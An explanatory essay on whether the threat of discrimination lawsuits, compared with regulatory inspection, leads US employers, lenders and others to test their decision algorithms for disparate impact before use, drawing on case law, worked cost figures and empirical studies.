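# Has the Threat of Lawsuits Made Firms Test Their Decision Algorithms Before Use?

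## What the law requires, what firms test, and what would show cause

Employers, lenders, landlords and insurers in the United States use algorithms to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, a flat or an insurance policy, and at what price. The algorithm is usually a statistical model that scores each new applicant using records of which past applicants repaid, did well in the job or filed a claim. The model can reject one racial group, or one sex, far more often than another even if nobody intended it. Discrimination law can make the firm pay when that happens without a good reason, and consumer protection law can make it pay for misleading or unfairly harming its customers.

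There are three main answers to whether the threat of lawsuits has made firms test their models before using them. The first is that it has, because a firm that may have to defend its model in court will look for problems first. The second is that regulatory inspection is the main cause of testing, because firms test what examiners will ask to see. The third is that fear of lawsuits discourages testing, because a test that finds a disparity leaves a record that a plaintiff can use. All three could be partly right, in different sectors. The answer also matters for proposals to rely on liability to make developers of the most capable AI models test them for safety.

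### Griggs and the three-step test

Discrimination law can apply to an algorithm in two ways. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as a lender would if its model deducted points from women. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Algorithms mostly raise concerns about disparate impact. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that designers are unlikely to set out to discriminate, and that their models often don't use protected characteristics at all.

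The doctrine began with the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs that only white employees had held until then. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants at a substantially higher rate than white applicants. The justices ruled unanimously against the company, even though the appeals court had found no intent to discriminate and the company was paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted high school training. Under the Court's "business necessity" test, an exclusionary requirement is unlawful if the employer cannot show that it relates to job performance.

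Duke Power could not show that its diploma and test requirements were related to the work because it had adopted them "without meaningful study." A vice president testified that the company judged they would improve the workforce. Employees who met neither requirement were performing satisfactorily. So the founding disparate-impact case concerned an untested screening tool, and the ruling put the burden of proof on the employer. That gave prudent employers a reason to study their tools, but the ruling did not require them to do so before use, and an employer that expects no lawsuit has little legal reason to do a study at all.

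Courts now assess a disparate-impact claim in three steps. First, the plaintiff must show that a practice produces a disparity. The defendant must then justify the practice by a business need, such as predicting default or job performance. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), meaning another model or practice that serves the business purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. A disparity alone does not establish a violation. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the basic reason: groups may differ on average in the outcome the firm wants to predict, for instance because some had access to worse schools.

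The rule on alternatives has changed several times, as Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. Soon after *Griggs*, several appeals courts required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In *Albemarle Paper Company v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court said, almost in passing, that the plaintiff must show that one did. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), it made this harder to prove. Congress responded in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 by restoring the law on alternatives as it had stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, but the law had been unclear then too. Courts and agencies still disagree about how closely an alternative must match the original and how much extra cost a firm must accept.

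A firm's incentive to test depends a good deal on who carries this burden. A firm that must prove it searched for alternatives needs a search on file before anyone sues, but it can wait if the plaintiff must produce the alternative, usually without the firm's data or modelling tools. Black, Koepke and their co-authors want courts to impose a duty of reasonable search on firms for roughly this reason. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, in *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, observe that case law and regulation had largely overlooked the LDA requirement until regulators took it up for lending in the 2020s. So for most of the doctrine's history, the threat that a plaintiff would produce a better model in court was mostly theoretical.

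### What a test measures

A firm could run a test in advance for each step of the lawsuit. It can measure the disparity, check how well the model predicts, and try other models to see whether one predicts about as well with less disparity.

Take the disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening model advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women to an interview. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

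0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact. This rule of thumb comes from guidelines that four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued in 1978. The EEOC is now close to rescinding them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The model in the example has a ratio of exactly 0.8. If it had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the model would have failed.

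The ratio is a crude measure. It doesn't account for sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance (a standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.16), but with 1,000 in each group, the same rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The ratio can also mislead when selection rates are very low or very high. A model that advances 2 percent of men and 1.5 percent of women fails with a ratio of 0.75, although the gap is only half a percentage point, while one that advances 95 percent of men and 80 percent of women passes with a ratio of 0.84, despite a gap of fifteen points.

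Practitioners know this and use other measures alongside it. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about testing in US lending. Besides impact ratios, participants described using standardized mean differences (the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores) and checking whether a gap is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. They also described reviewing a model's inputs one by one to remove protected characteristics and close proxies for them. This review guards against disparate treatment, but a model that passes it can still have a large disparate impact.

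Now suppose the employer looks for an LDA. The developers build a second model and run both models on the same 200 applicants, of whom 50 men and 50 women would do the job well.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men advanced, of 100 | 50 | 47 |
| Women advanced, of 100 | 40 | 43 |
| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Good candidates among the 90 advanced | 75 | 74 |
| Correct decisions, of 200 | 160 (80%) | 158 (79%) |

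Model B fills the same 90 interview slots, loses one good candidate and closes more than half of the gap. Models like it are common. Two models can be wrong equally often but about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity, and one model's errors may fall more heavily on a particular group. Black and colleagues conclude in their 2024 article that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model almost always exists. They cite a search by an independent monitor at the online lender Upstart that found models with smaller disparities and comparable performance. They add that the reduction may be small. A developer who compares candidate models only on accuracy will also not see which has the smaller disparity.

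Whether Model B would count as an LDA in court is less certain. Some courts have asked for an "equally effective" alternative, and a defendant would argue that Model B's 79 falls short of 80. The EEOC has suggested a looser standard, "comparably effective". For housing, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) expressly rejected the "equally effective" standard.

The figures in the table also come from only 200 people, and data from the next 200 might reverse them. Laufer and colleagues show that if no two applicants are identical, one can always write a rule that has perfect accuracy on one dataset and zero disparity on another. The rule selects exactly the people who turned out well in the first dataset and everybody in the second. It beats any real model on those datasets, but no employer would want it. A fair comparison needs held-out data, meaning records that the developers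 did not use to build either model. A firm can set such data aside during development, but a court comparing the firm's model with a plaintiff's has none.

Accuracy becomes harder to measure once the model is in use. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and it may wait years to learn whether the others do. Disparities in selection are easier to measure, since this takes only the decisions and the applicants' demographic data. A later audit can therefore establish that a gap exists, but it is less able to show whether the firm could have avoided it. This is a technical reason to test before use, in addition to the obvious reason that the model has not yet harmed anyone.

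Kleinberg and colleagues add that people can test an algorithm in this way but not a hiring manager. A tester can run the algorithm on past applicants, change a single feature and see whether the decision changes. The tester can also check which outcome the developers chose for it to predict. This works only if the firm keeps the training data and design records, which Kleinberg and colleagues think the law should require.

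### Which law covers which sector

The three-step test is broadly similar across employment, credit and housing, but who can use it against a firm differs among them. In insurance, the test applies only in part.

| Sector | Main law | Who can bring a case | Routine inspection for discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Workers and applicants, after a complaint to the EEOC; the EEOC | None under Title VII |
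| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974); Fair Housing Act for mortgages | Borrowers and applicants; federal regulators | Yes, by financial regulators |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act (1968) | Tenants and buyers; HUD and the Justice Department | Generally none for private landlords |
| Insurance | State insurance law; Fair Housing Act for homeowners' insurance | Mainly state insurance regulators; private rights vary by state | By state regulators, with varying attention to discrimination |

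Enforcement of Title VII depends heavily on complaints from victims of discrimination. A rejected applicant must first complain to the EEOC, which investigates and then either sues or issues a notice that allows the applicant to sue. The agency seldom sues. The employment law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the 2026 fiscal year, nationwide and across every kind of discrimination the agency handles. Applicants can hardly complain about a model if they do not know it exists.

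Lenders face examiners as well as lawsuits from borrowers. Financial regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) have the authority to inspect a lender's practices routinely, even without suspecting discrimination. This authority has a gap that matters for algorithms. Black and colleagues note in the interview study that the fair lending regime covers the institutions that extend credit but not, for instance, the vendors that sell them credit scores.

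In housing, HUD's 2023 rule sets out the same three burdens and cites the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities*, which confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. HUD refused to exempt homeowners' insurance as a category and left insurers' objections to be decided case by case. States regulate most other insurance. Their statutes typically forbid "unfairly discriminatory" rates, which traditionally means prices that do not track expected losses. An insurer can therefore comply while using a model that has a large disparate impact, as long as the model predicts claims.

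Federal agencies have been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since 2025. Plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumer lawyers.

### Four kinds of legal pressure

People in these industries use the single term "legal risk" for at least four risks, which give a firm different reasons to test.

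Litigation risk is a firm's expected cost from private and enforcement suits combined. People who claim that a firm's decision harmed them bring private suits, which can end in damages. Public authorities such as the EEOC or the Justice Department bring enforcement suits, which can end in penalties or an order to change the practice. Both kinds of suit come after the harm, and any given firm is unlikely to face either in a given year.

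Under supervision, examiners visit on a schedule, without waiting for a complaint. They ask what the firm has tested and how, and can direct it to correct what they find lacking. A mandate goes further and requires the test, as New York City's Local Law 144 does for certain automated hiring tools. A firm under a mandate can break the law by failing to test, even if its model is unbiased.

One lawyer at a lender told Black and colleagues that without "fair lending legal risk" the firm would not review its models at all. The same lawyer said the firm searched for less discriminatory models "more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than from worry about litigation. A survey that asked only whether legal risk motivates testing would not distinguish the threat of lawsuits from the threat of exams.

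The four depend on one another. Examiners can refer a lender's unresolved deficiencies for formal enforcement, which is presumably part of why lenders take examiners seriously. So the claim that inspection matters more than lawsuits means that firms test much more when they face both examiners and the threat of lawsuits than when they face the threat alone. It cannot mean that inspection would work if lawsuits were impossible.

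### What would show cause

To judge between the three answers in any sector, one needs to know four things:

1. Does the firm test?
2. Does it test before use?
3. Which legal pressure made it test?
4. Did the result change what the firm deployed?

It can be hard to establish whether a firm tests at all. Firms rarely publish their results, and those that test on their lawyers' instructions may do so to keep the results confidential, so a lack of published results does not prove that a firm has not tested. A bias audit, which reports a system's outcomes by group, does not necessarily show that the firm tested before use, because it often describes a system that has been making decisions for months. Testing also has no effect on decisions if the firm never changes a model in response. An engineer in the lending interviews said that an executive may decide, within company policy, that a less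 discriminatory model is not worth its cost, and go ahead with the original.

The cause is the hardest of the four to establish, as lending shows. Almost all regulated lenders have procedures for testing their models for discrimination, and borrowers have been able to sue lenders for discrimination for about fifty years. But the same lenders also face examiners and enforcement suits, and they have commercial motives as well. A bank would check how well its model predicts default even if no discrimination statute existed, because bad loans cost it money. It therefore already has the statisticians and repayment data that a disparity test needs. With all these causes present at once, we can't tell from the fact that lenders test whether lawsuits were decisive or hardly mattered.

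For the same reason, evidence that firms test for accuracy is weak evidence that the threat of lawsuits made them test. Evidence that they measure disparities or search for LDAs is stronger, since few firms have a commercial reason to do either.

Better evidence comes from settings where one pressure varies and the others stay roughly constant. Employers face private suits and enforcement suits, but no examiners check their compliance with Title VII. If lawsuits were enough to make firms test, employers should test for disparities about as much as lenders do. The comparison is loose, because employers usually have worse data on outcomes than banks have on repayment, but a large difference would still need explaining. Changes over time also help. If lenders kept testing for years after examiners stopped asking about it, inspection could not be the only reason they test, although some of the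 continued testing might come from habit or a belief that the examiners will return.

It is easy to read too much into lawsuits that end in a promise to test. A settlement may well make the defendant test, but the cause is then an order directed at one company. The theory that the threat of lawsuits drives testing is about firms that have not been sued but test because they might be.

Participants in the lending interviews credited regulators' examinations for the testing far more than private suits, and they are better placed to know than any outsider. But the researchers approached more than 100 people, partly through their own professional networks, and 35 took part. A compliance lawyer who sits through examinations may also see little of the litigation fears that led the board to fund her department. The interviews are probably the best direct evidence on motive for any of the four sectors,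 but they need support from comparisons.

Tests and lawsuits might also appear together because the tests led to the lawsuits, since an audit that reports an impact ratio of 0.6 gives applicants evidence to sue with. The number of lawsuits is also weak evidence of whether the threat works. There may be few because the threat led firms to fix their models, leaving few applicants with a case, but there may be just as few if no firm takes the threat seriously, because people rejected by a model seldom learn that it scored them.

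## The case that the threat of lawsuits makes firms test

A firm that uses a model to screen people can foresee that some of those it rejects may sue, and that losing would be expensive. Testing the model first lets the firm fix a disparity before anyone has a claim, and gives it evidence to show a court if somebody sues anyway. The firm therefore tests out of self-interest, without an official telling it to.

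The argument is attractive partly because no regulator needs to know how each firm should test. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, formalizes this point. A regulator that cannot observe each firm's risk must set one standard for all, which will be too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. A firm that must pay for the harm it does can match its precautions to its own risk. A lender with a new model and a million applicants has more to lose than one with a simple scorecard and a thousand, so it should test more.

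### When a test pays for itself

Let p0 be the chance of a costly suit if the firm does not test, p1 the chance if it does, L the loss from such a suit and c the cost of testing. A firm that cares only about expected cost will test when

(p0 − p1) × L > c

Suppose, purely for illustration, that L is $10 million and c is $200,000. If testing would lower the chance of a suit from 5 percent to 2 percent, it saves

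(0.05 − 0.02) × $10,000,000 = $300,000

and the firm should test. A second firm faces the same loss and the same cost of testing, but its risk is only 2 percent to begin with, and testing would lower it to 0.5 percent:

(0.02 − 0.005) × $10,000,000 = $150,000

The test is not worth buying for this firm. It removes three quarters of the risk rather than three fifths, but the firm had less risk to begin with. On these figures, even a perfect test is not worth buying for a firm whose initial risk is below 2 percent.

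The firm's decision therefore depends heavily on p0, which is the chance that the model does unlawful harm multiplied by the chance that somebody then brings a costly suit. Shavell's model separates the two. Suppose the first firm's 5 percent came from a 50 percent chance of an unlawful disparity and a 10 percent chance of a suit if there is one, and that testing cuts the 50 percent to 20. If the chance of a suit were 4 percent instead of 10, the same test would lower the overall risk from 2 percent to 0.8 percent and save only $120,000. The firm would skip the test, although its model would be just as likely to discriminate as before.

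The firm's assets matter in the same way, because it cannot lose more than it has. If the first firm were worth only $5 million, the test would save it at most $150,000. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: the chance of escaping suit, the inability to pay, administrative cost, and who knows more about the risk.

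The basic model assumes that firms know how much harm they could do, but a firm that has never tested its algorithm has to guess p0 before deciding whether to pay for a test. When Shavell relaxes this assumption, firms that underestimate the risk take even less care, so the firms that most need a test may think they don't need one.

### Why vendors would sell tested tools

Many employers buy their screening models from vendors, so the threat of lawsuits has to influence vendors too. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues explain how it could. Because Title VII makes employers responsible for their hiring decisions, employers want tools that will not get them sued, which gives vendors a reason to build such tools.

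A tested tool helps the employer at several points in a lawsuit. If its selection rates satisfy the four-fifths rule, the plaintiff will struggle to show a disparity, and under the 1978 federal guidelines the employer does not have to prove that the tool predicts job performance. If the vendor has already looked for less discriminatory versions, the plaintiff is less likely to find one that the employer should have used. This search used to be difficult but is now almost trivial for models with many inputs, and Raghavan and colleagues suggest that skipping it could become a legal risk.

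In April 2019 they also searched the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments, including white papers and webinars, to see what the vendors claimed to do. Fifteen mentioned bias, at least in general terms. Only seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact in their own products, and three of those named the four-fifths rule. Several, including HireVue and pymetrics, said they built a model, tested it for adverse impact, changed it if they found any, and tested it again. HireVue and pymetrics changed the model by removing or downweighting inputs that correlated strongly with a protected characteristic. If these descriptions are accurate, the vendors tested their models before using them to score real applicants.

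The review could not establish whether the vendors' claims are accurate, because the researchers had only what vendors chose to publish. Good & Co. had posted a detailed audit of how its scores differed across demographic groups, but most websites did not make clear whether the vendor had validated its models. A vendor with a sparse website may still have been testing diligently. The review also could not establish motive. Raghavan and colleagues offer employers' aversion to legal risk only as "one possible explanation" for the use of the four-fifths rule. Many of these vendors had set out to be fairer than human recruiters, and a claim to satisfy a federal rule of thumb is good marketing.

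Still, the vendors' choice of measure suggests that the law had some influence. Every vendor that made a concrete claim about bias defined it by outcomes and the four-fifths rule. Many vendors employ industrial psychologists, whose professional principles explicitly reject equal outcomes as a requirement of fairness and give more weight to whether a test predicts performance equally well for each group. So the vendors took their standard from discrimination law rather than from the profession that designs these tests. That legal standard gives them little reason to check whether their tools rank members of one group less accurately than members of another, and a tool with this flaw can still pass the four-fifths rule comfortably.

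### A duty to search for alternatives

Firms would have a stronger incentive to test if they could lose a case for not looking for an LDA. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that existing law supports a duty to look. In the second step of a disparate-impact case, the firm defends its model as a business necessity. They argue that the model is hardly necessary if the firm could, with reasonable effort, have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity.

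Some courts have read the law this way. The main support comes from early appeals court rulings, led by *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), that made employers show there was no acceptable alternative. Black and colleagues read *Albemarle* as not overturning those rulings. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers were supposed to look for alternatives when validating a test. In 2006, in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.*, an appeals court still treated proof that other measures would not work as part of the employer's burden.

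Black and colleagues argue that a less discriminatory alternative almost certainly exists, because many different models can predict about equally well (model multiplicity). A court therefore need only ask how hard the firm looked for one. This is their reply to the usual objection that nobody can prove that no better alternative exists. A firm would have to collect or infer applicants' demographic data, measure disparities before and after deployment, compare candidate models and record why it stopped searching. It would not have to find the least discriminatory model.

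This reading of the law is respectable, but a firm could not safely rely on a court to adopt it. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 requires the plaintiff to demonstrate an alternative. HUD's 2013 housing rule does the same, on the ground that neither side should have to prove a negative. Black and colleagues call their proposal novel because no court has yet addressed the question. The 1978 guidelines may also soon no longer be in effect.

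Black and colleagues' case for the duty also counts against the idea that lawsuits have been enough without it, because they conclude that defendants have had "little incentive" to look for alternatives. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), a paper on model multiplicity, says only that firms are "theoretically incentivized" to search, for fear that somebody else will find a better model.

Sceptics also worry about c, since a search for a less discriminatory algorithm could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a stopping rule. The developer retrains the model repeatedly, with random variation, and after each round calculates an upper bound on the expected reduction in disparity from training one more model. When that bound is too small to justify the cost of training, the developer stops and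 keeps the calculation to show a court. On public credit and housing datasets, the gain per extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten.

This part of the search therefore seems to require little effort. But the rule covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, and the bigger improvements may come from collecting better data or predicting a different outcome. The firm also has to decide how much a given reduction in disparity is worth, and courts and regulators have not specified this.

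### Whether anyone will sue

The argument's weakest premise is that firms expect to be sued. Kim and Eisler (2026) point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that applicants often do not know an algorithm processed their application. Even an applicant who suspects it sees only her own rejection, not each group's selection rate. Kim and Eisler think disparate-impact law fits algorithms better than it fitted human managers, and they blame this lack of information for the absence of a wave of successful suits. Rejections by an algorithm are usually hard to trace and widely dispersed, and Shavell had noted in general terms that either feature may keep victims from suing.

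A plaintiff who does sue may be unable to build a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), even if the firm hands over its model and data, because she is unlikely to have the expertise and computing power. The independent monitor at Upstart had the company's cooperation and still took most of two years to identify viable alternatives. Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative, and then declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying that it would reduce accuracy too much.

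L may also be smaller than $10 million. In 2023 the EEOC settled with iTutorGroup for $365,000 over software that automatically rejected applicants because of their age. If that were the whole loss, a $200,000 test would have to cut the chance of a suit by 55 percentage points to pay for itself. Legal fees and bad publicity increase the loss, but perhaps not enough to justify the test.

The best reply is that plaintiffs can sue as a group. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together, because thousands of managers had made their own decisions and the plaintiffs could not point to a common practice. A model, however, applies the same criteria to everyone. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court allowed a nationwide group action to proceed, calling a vendor's screening system a "unified policy". In a group action, only one applicant has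 to discover the problem, and the firm's loss covers everyone the model rejected. If suits were ten times rarer than in the first example but cost $100 million each, the test would still save $300,000, provided the firm had $100 million to lose. A firm that feared ruin would pay more than that to reduce the risk.

Another reply relies on discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. An opaque model gives a firm little protection there. As Kim and Eisler note, a plaintiff can show a disparity without understanding the model, by running it on a set of applicants and comparing the results, and a firm that cannot explain its own model will have trouble justifying it. This reply is persuasive for cases that reach discovery, but someone must first file a plausible complaint, and firms can object that the model is a trade secret. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that if firms need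 not keep their records, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

Kim and Eisler would get around the victims' ignorance by letting testers submit fictitious applications and sue over the results, as the Supreme Court has allowed housing testers to do since 1982. They would also require firms to report outcomes by group and give regulators a right to audit aggregate results. These last two proposals are sensible, but they are regulation, and if lawsuits need them to be a credible threat, then it takes a regulator as well as lawsuits to make firms test.

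### Who bears the loss

The inequality assumes that the firm that can test the model is also the firm that will pay for any loss. When an employer buys a model from a vendor, these are often different firms, and their contract can shift the loss between them. The vendor might promise to reimburse the employer, or it might cap its own liability. If the cap is $500,000 and the other figures are those of the first example, testing saves the vendor $15,000 but costs $200,000, so the vendor will not test. The employer then bears nearly all of the risk, but it cannot easily test or change a model it did not build.

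An employer should be willing to pay extra for a tested model, and a vendor with twenty such clients could cover the cost of one test by charging each an extra $10,000. This works only if employers can tell a tested model from one merely advertised as tested, and if the clients share a model. Eight of the 18 vendors that Raghavan and colleagues reviewed built assessments from each client's own employee data, so one test would not cover all of such a vendor's clients.

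Courts could also hold vendors directly liable to applicants, a theory that the *Mobley* court has allowed to proceed. A cap agreed with the employer would not bind the applicants, so the vendor, which is best placed to test, would have a reason to do so. But Kim and Eisler describe vendor liability as uncertain, and many vendors are small. Of the 18 in the 2019 review, 14 had 50 or fewer employees, and the least well funded had raised about $1 million. If that were all a vendor had, the three-point fall in risk would be worth at most $30,000 to it, however large the damages.

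## The case that inspection works and lawsuits do less

The rival view is that inspection does more than lawsuits to make disparity testing part of the routine large firms follow when they approve new models. Lawsuits are rare and concern harm already done, so they are badly suited to getting testing into that routine and keeping it there. An examiner comes back every year or two and asks to see the test results, and after a visit or two the firm has made producing them part of someone's job.

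An examiner can matter even when the penalties are small. The second firm in the last section refused to spend $200,000 on a test that would have saved it $150,000 in expected legal losses. Suppose an examiner is 80 percent likely to ask for the test this year, and that having nothing to show would cost the firm $400,000 in remedial work and delayed approvals. Skipping the test now has an expected cost of

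0.80 × $400,000 = $320,000

on top of the legal risk, so the firm buys it. The figures are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them much. Examiners penalize a missing test, which is easy to spot. Courts penalize unlawful harm, which somebody has to discover and then prove.

### How an examination works

Bank regulators have the most developed inspection system. A fair lending examination starts with a request for documents, such as the lender's policies, its application data, the documentation for its scoring models and any tests it has run on them. A lender that has never tested a model has no test results to send. The examiners then interview staff and run their own analyses, for instance checking whether the lender refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar credit records.

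Examiners discuss their findings with management and write a report on what the lender must correct. At the next examination, they check whether the lender has done so. If the problem is serious or the lender does not fix it, the regulator can start an enforcement action. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires regulators to refer a lender to the Justice Department when they have reason to believe it has a pattern or practice of illegally denying applications.

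Title VII enforcement, by contrast, usually waits for a victim to file a complaint, called a charge, with the EEOC, and few victims do. Dobbin and Kalev (2021), in *The Civil Rights Revolution at Work*, cite an estimate that fewer than 1 percent of full-time Black workers who say they have experienced discrimination at work have filed a charge. Fewer than 3 percent of those who file get even a nominally favourable outcome, which implies that fewer than 3 in 10,000 of those who say they have experienced discrimination get one. Many victims fear retaliation, do not know their rights or cannot pay a lawyer. The EEOC itself takes only about 0.2 percent of charges to court.

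### Compliance reviews and lawsuits, 1971–2002

Federal contractors used to face inspections too. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), part of the Labor Department, required larger contractors to audit their own workforces every year and write plans for hiring and promoting women and minorities. It could select any contractor for a compliance review, in which officials examined the firm's employment practices and asked for changes. The OFCCP could not sue, but it could seek back pay and, as a last resort, bar the firm from federal contracts. The same employers could also be sued under Title VII, so researchers can compare inspections and lawsuits within one sector.

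Kalev and Dobbin (2006) provide the best comparison in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, a study of 814 workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They matched employers' annual reports to the EEOC on the race and sex of their staff with a survey that asked when each workplace had first faced a review or a discrimination suit, and how many it had faced in all. They then estimated how the make-up of management changed after these events. Their method compares each workplace with itself at other times, removes nationwide trends, and controls for factors such as the workplace's size and diversity programmes.

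The table converts their estimates into changes in the odds that a manager belongs to each group.

| Event | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review before 1981 | +34% | +18% | +28% |
| First review, 1981–1992 | +8% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| First review, 1993–2002 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| First lawsuit before 1981 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
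| First lawsuit, 1981–1992 | +10% | No clear effect | −4% |
| First lawsuit, 1993–2002 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Each review | No clear effect | +3% | +3% |
| Each lawsuit | +2% | +2% | +2% |

Odds are a group's share of management jobs divided by everyone else's share. White women held 15 percent of these jobs in the median workplace, so their odds were 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176. Increasing those odds by 34 percent raises their share to about 19 percent. That gain of four percentage points from a single review is large, given that white women's average share rose by 11 points over the whole period.

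The early reviews also had lasting effects. For white women and Black men, a first review in the 1970s made about as much difference in the 1990s as it had at the time, and for Black women the estimated effect grew. The effects of first reviews from the 1980s had mostly faded by the 1990s. Kalev and Dobbin argue that the early reviews had lasting effects because they changed how firms hired and promoted people, while lawsuits only made managers careful for a time. They cite research finding that leaders of repeatedly sued employers often dismissed the problem as an isolated anomaly and focused on fighting the case.

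The study measures who became a manager, not whether anyone tested an algorithm. That outcome is also close to what the reviewers were asking for. By analogy, an examiner who asks for test reports will presumably get them, but the firm will not necessarily deploy a fairer model.

There are also statistical reasons for caution. Workplaces first reviewed before 1981 supply less than 5 percent of the yearly observations, so the most striking result probably rests on a few dozen workplaces. Of the managers who reported a lawsuit, 32 percent could not date the first one, compared with 18 percent for reviews, and Kalev and Dobbin estimated the missing dates. Errors in dating tend to make an effect look smaller, and they may have reduced the measured effect of lawsuits more than that of reviews. However, the conclusions held when Kalev and Dobbin left out the estimated dates.

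Lawsuits were more common than inspections among the employers in the data. Two thirds had faced a discrimination suit, and the median number among those was six. Only a third had faced a review, and the median among those was two, over as long as three decades. For an employer that faced its first suit in the 1980s and five more later, the estimates add up to a rise of about 20 percent in white women's odds, compared with 7 percent for an employer that had its first review in the 1980s and one more later. The figures are 10 and 2 percent for Black women, and 7 and 12 percent for Black men. These sums are rough, since some of the estimates are not statistically significant, but they suggest that lawsuits did at least as much as inspection after 1980.

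The reviews changed in the 1980s mainly by becoming weaker. The Reagan administration carried out more of them with half the staff and imposed fewer penalties. The number of people receiving back pay fell from 4,336 in 1980 to 499 in 1986, so frequent visits were evidently not enough. Kalev and Dobbin argue that the 1970s reviews worked by changing routines rather than by punishing firms, since lawsuits also punish firms and would otherwise have had similar effects. This argument is not entirely convincing, because losing its federal contracts could cost a firm far more than a typical lawsuit. They also cite a survey in which the severity of punishment did more to make managers comply than the certainty of detection. The evidence therefore supports inspection backed by serious penalties much more strongly than inspection alone.

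A bigger problem is that the comparison leaves out the threat of lawsuits. Title VII covers nearly every employer of any size, so if fear of being sued made all of them more careful, the statistical method would treat the improvement as part of the nationwide trend. Kalev and Dobbin can show what happened to employers after a suit, but the theory in the last section is mostly about employers that have not yet faced one.

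Some evidence concerns the threat of inspection itself. *Rage against the Iron Cage* (Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev 2015) used much the same data to study personnel reforms, including job tests for managers, which are probably the closest thing in the data to a screening algorithm. After employers introduced such tests, the share of managers from each of the seven disadvantaged groups fell on average. The researchers suspect that hiring managers resented the tests and applied them selectively. Being a federal contractor, and so open to review, reduced this harm, but an actual review or lawsuit did not have the same effect. They infer that people check their own decisions for bias when they expect someone else to check them, although the researchers did not observe this directly.

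### When lawsuits change firms

Other studies have found that lawsuits do change employers, but mainly large and well-known ones. Knight, Dobbin and Kalev (2022), in *Under the Radar*, followed 632 firms that the EEOC sued between 1997 and 2006, in cases where the plaintiffs won some relief. In the largest quarter of firms, those with more than 18,000 employees, every non-white group's share of management jobs rose. The gains were mostly at headquarters, where Black women went from 1.8 to 3.1 percent of managers, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 percent at other sites. Mid-sized firms showed no clear change overall. In the smallest quarter, with about 700 employees or fewer, the shares of Black men, Hispanic women and Asian American women fell.

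Knight and colleagues attribute the difference to visibility. Managers tend to see a discrimination suit as an attack on their authority and resist it or even retaliate. Investors, reporters and activists watch large companies, so executives there want to be seen to improve, especially at headquarters. The largest firms' headquarters improved whether or not the settlement required money or new policies, although only 48 of the 172 cases required neither. At those firms' other sites, where outsiders seldom look, people of color gained only when the settlement included such terms.

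Publicity also mattered among prominent companies. *For Law and Markets* (Hirsh and Cha, 2018) examined 171 high-profile suits that publicly traded companies settled between 1997 and 2007. White women, Black women and Black men gained access to management after resolutions that lowered the share price, drew national coverage or required policy changes. Costly payouts had no effect or a negative one. *Mandating Change* (Hirsh and Cha, 2017) compared court-ordered policies across about 500 suits. Specific plans for recruitment, hiring or promotion, together with arrangements to monitor them, helped all the groups studied. Policies meant to make employees more aware of their rights preceded declines.

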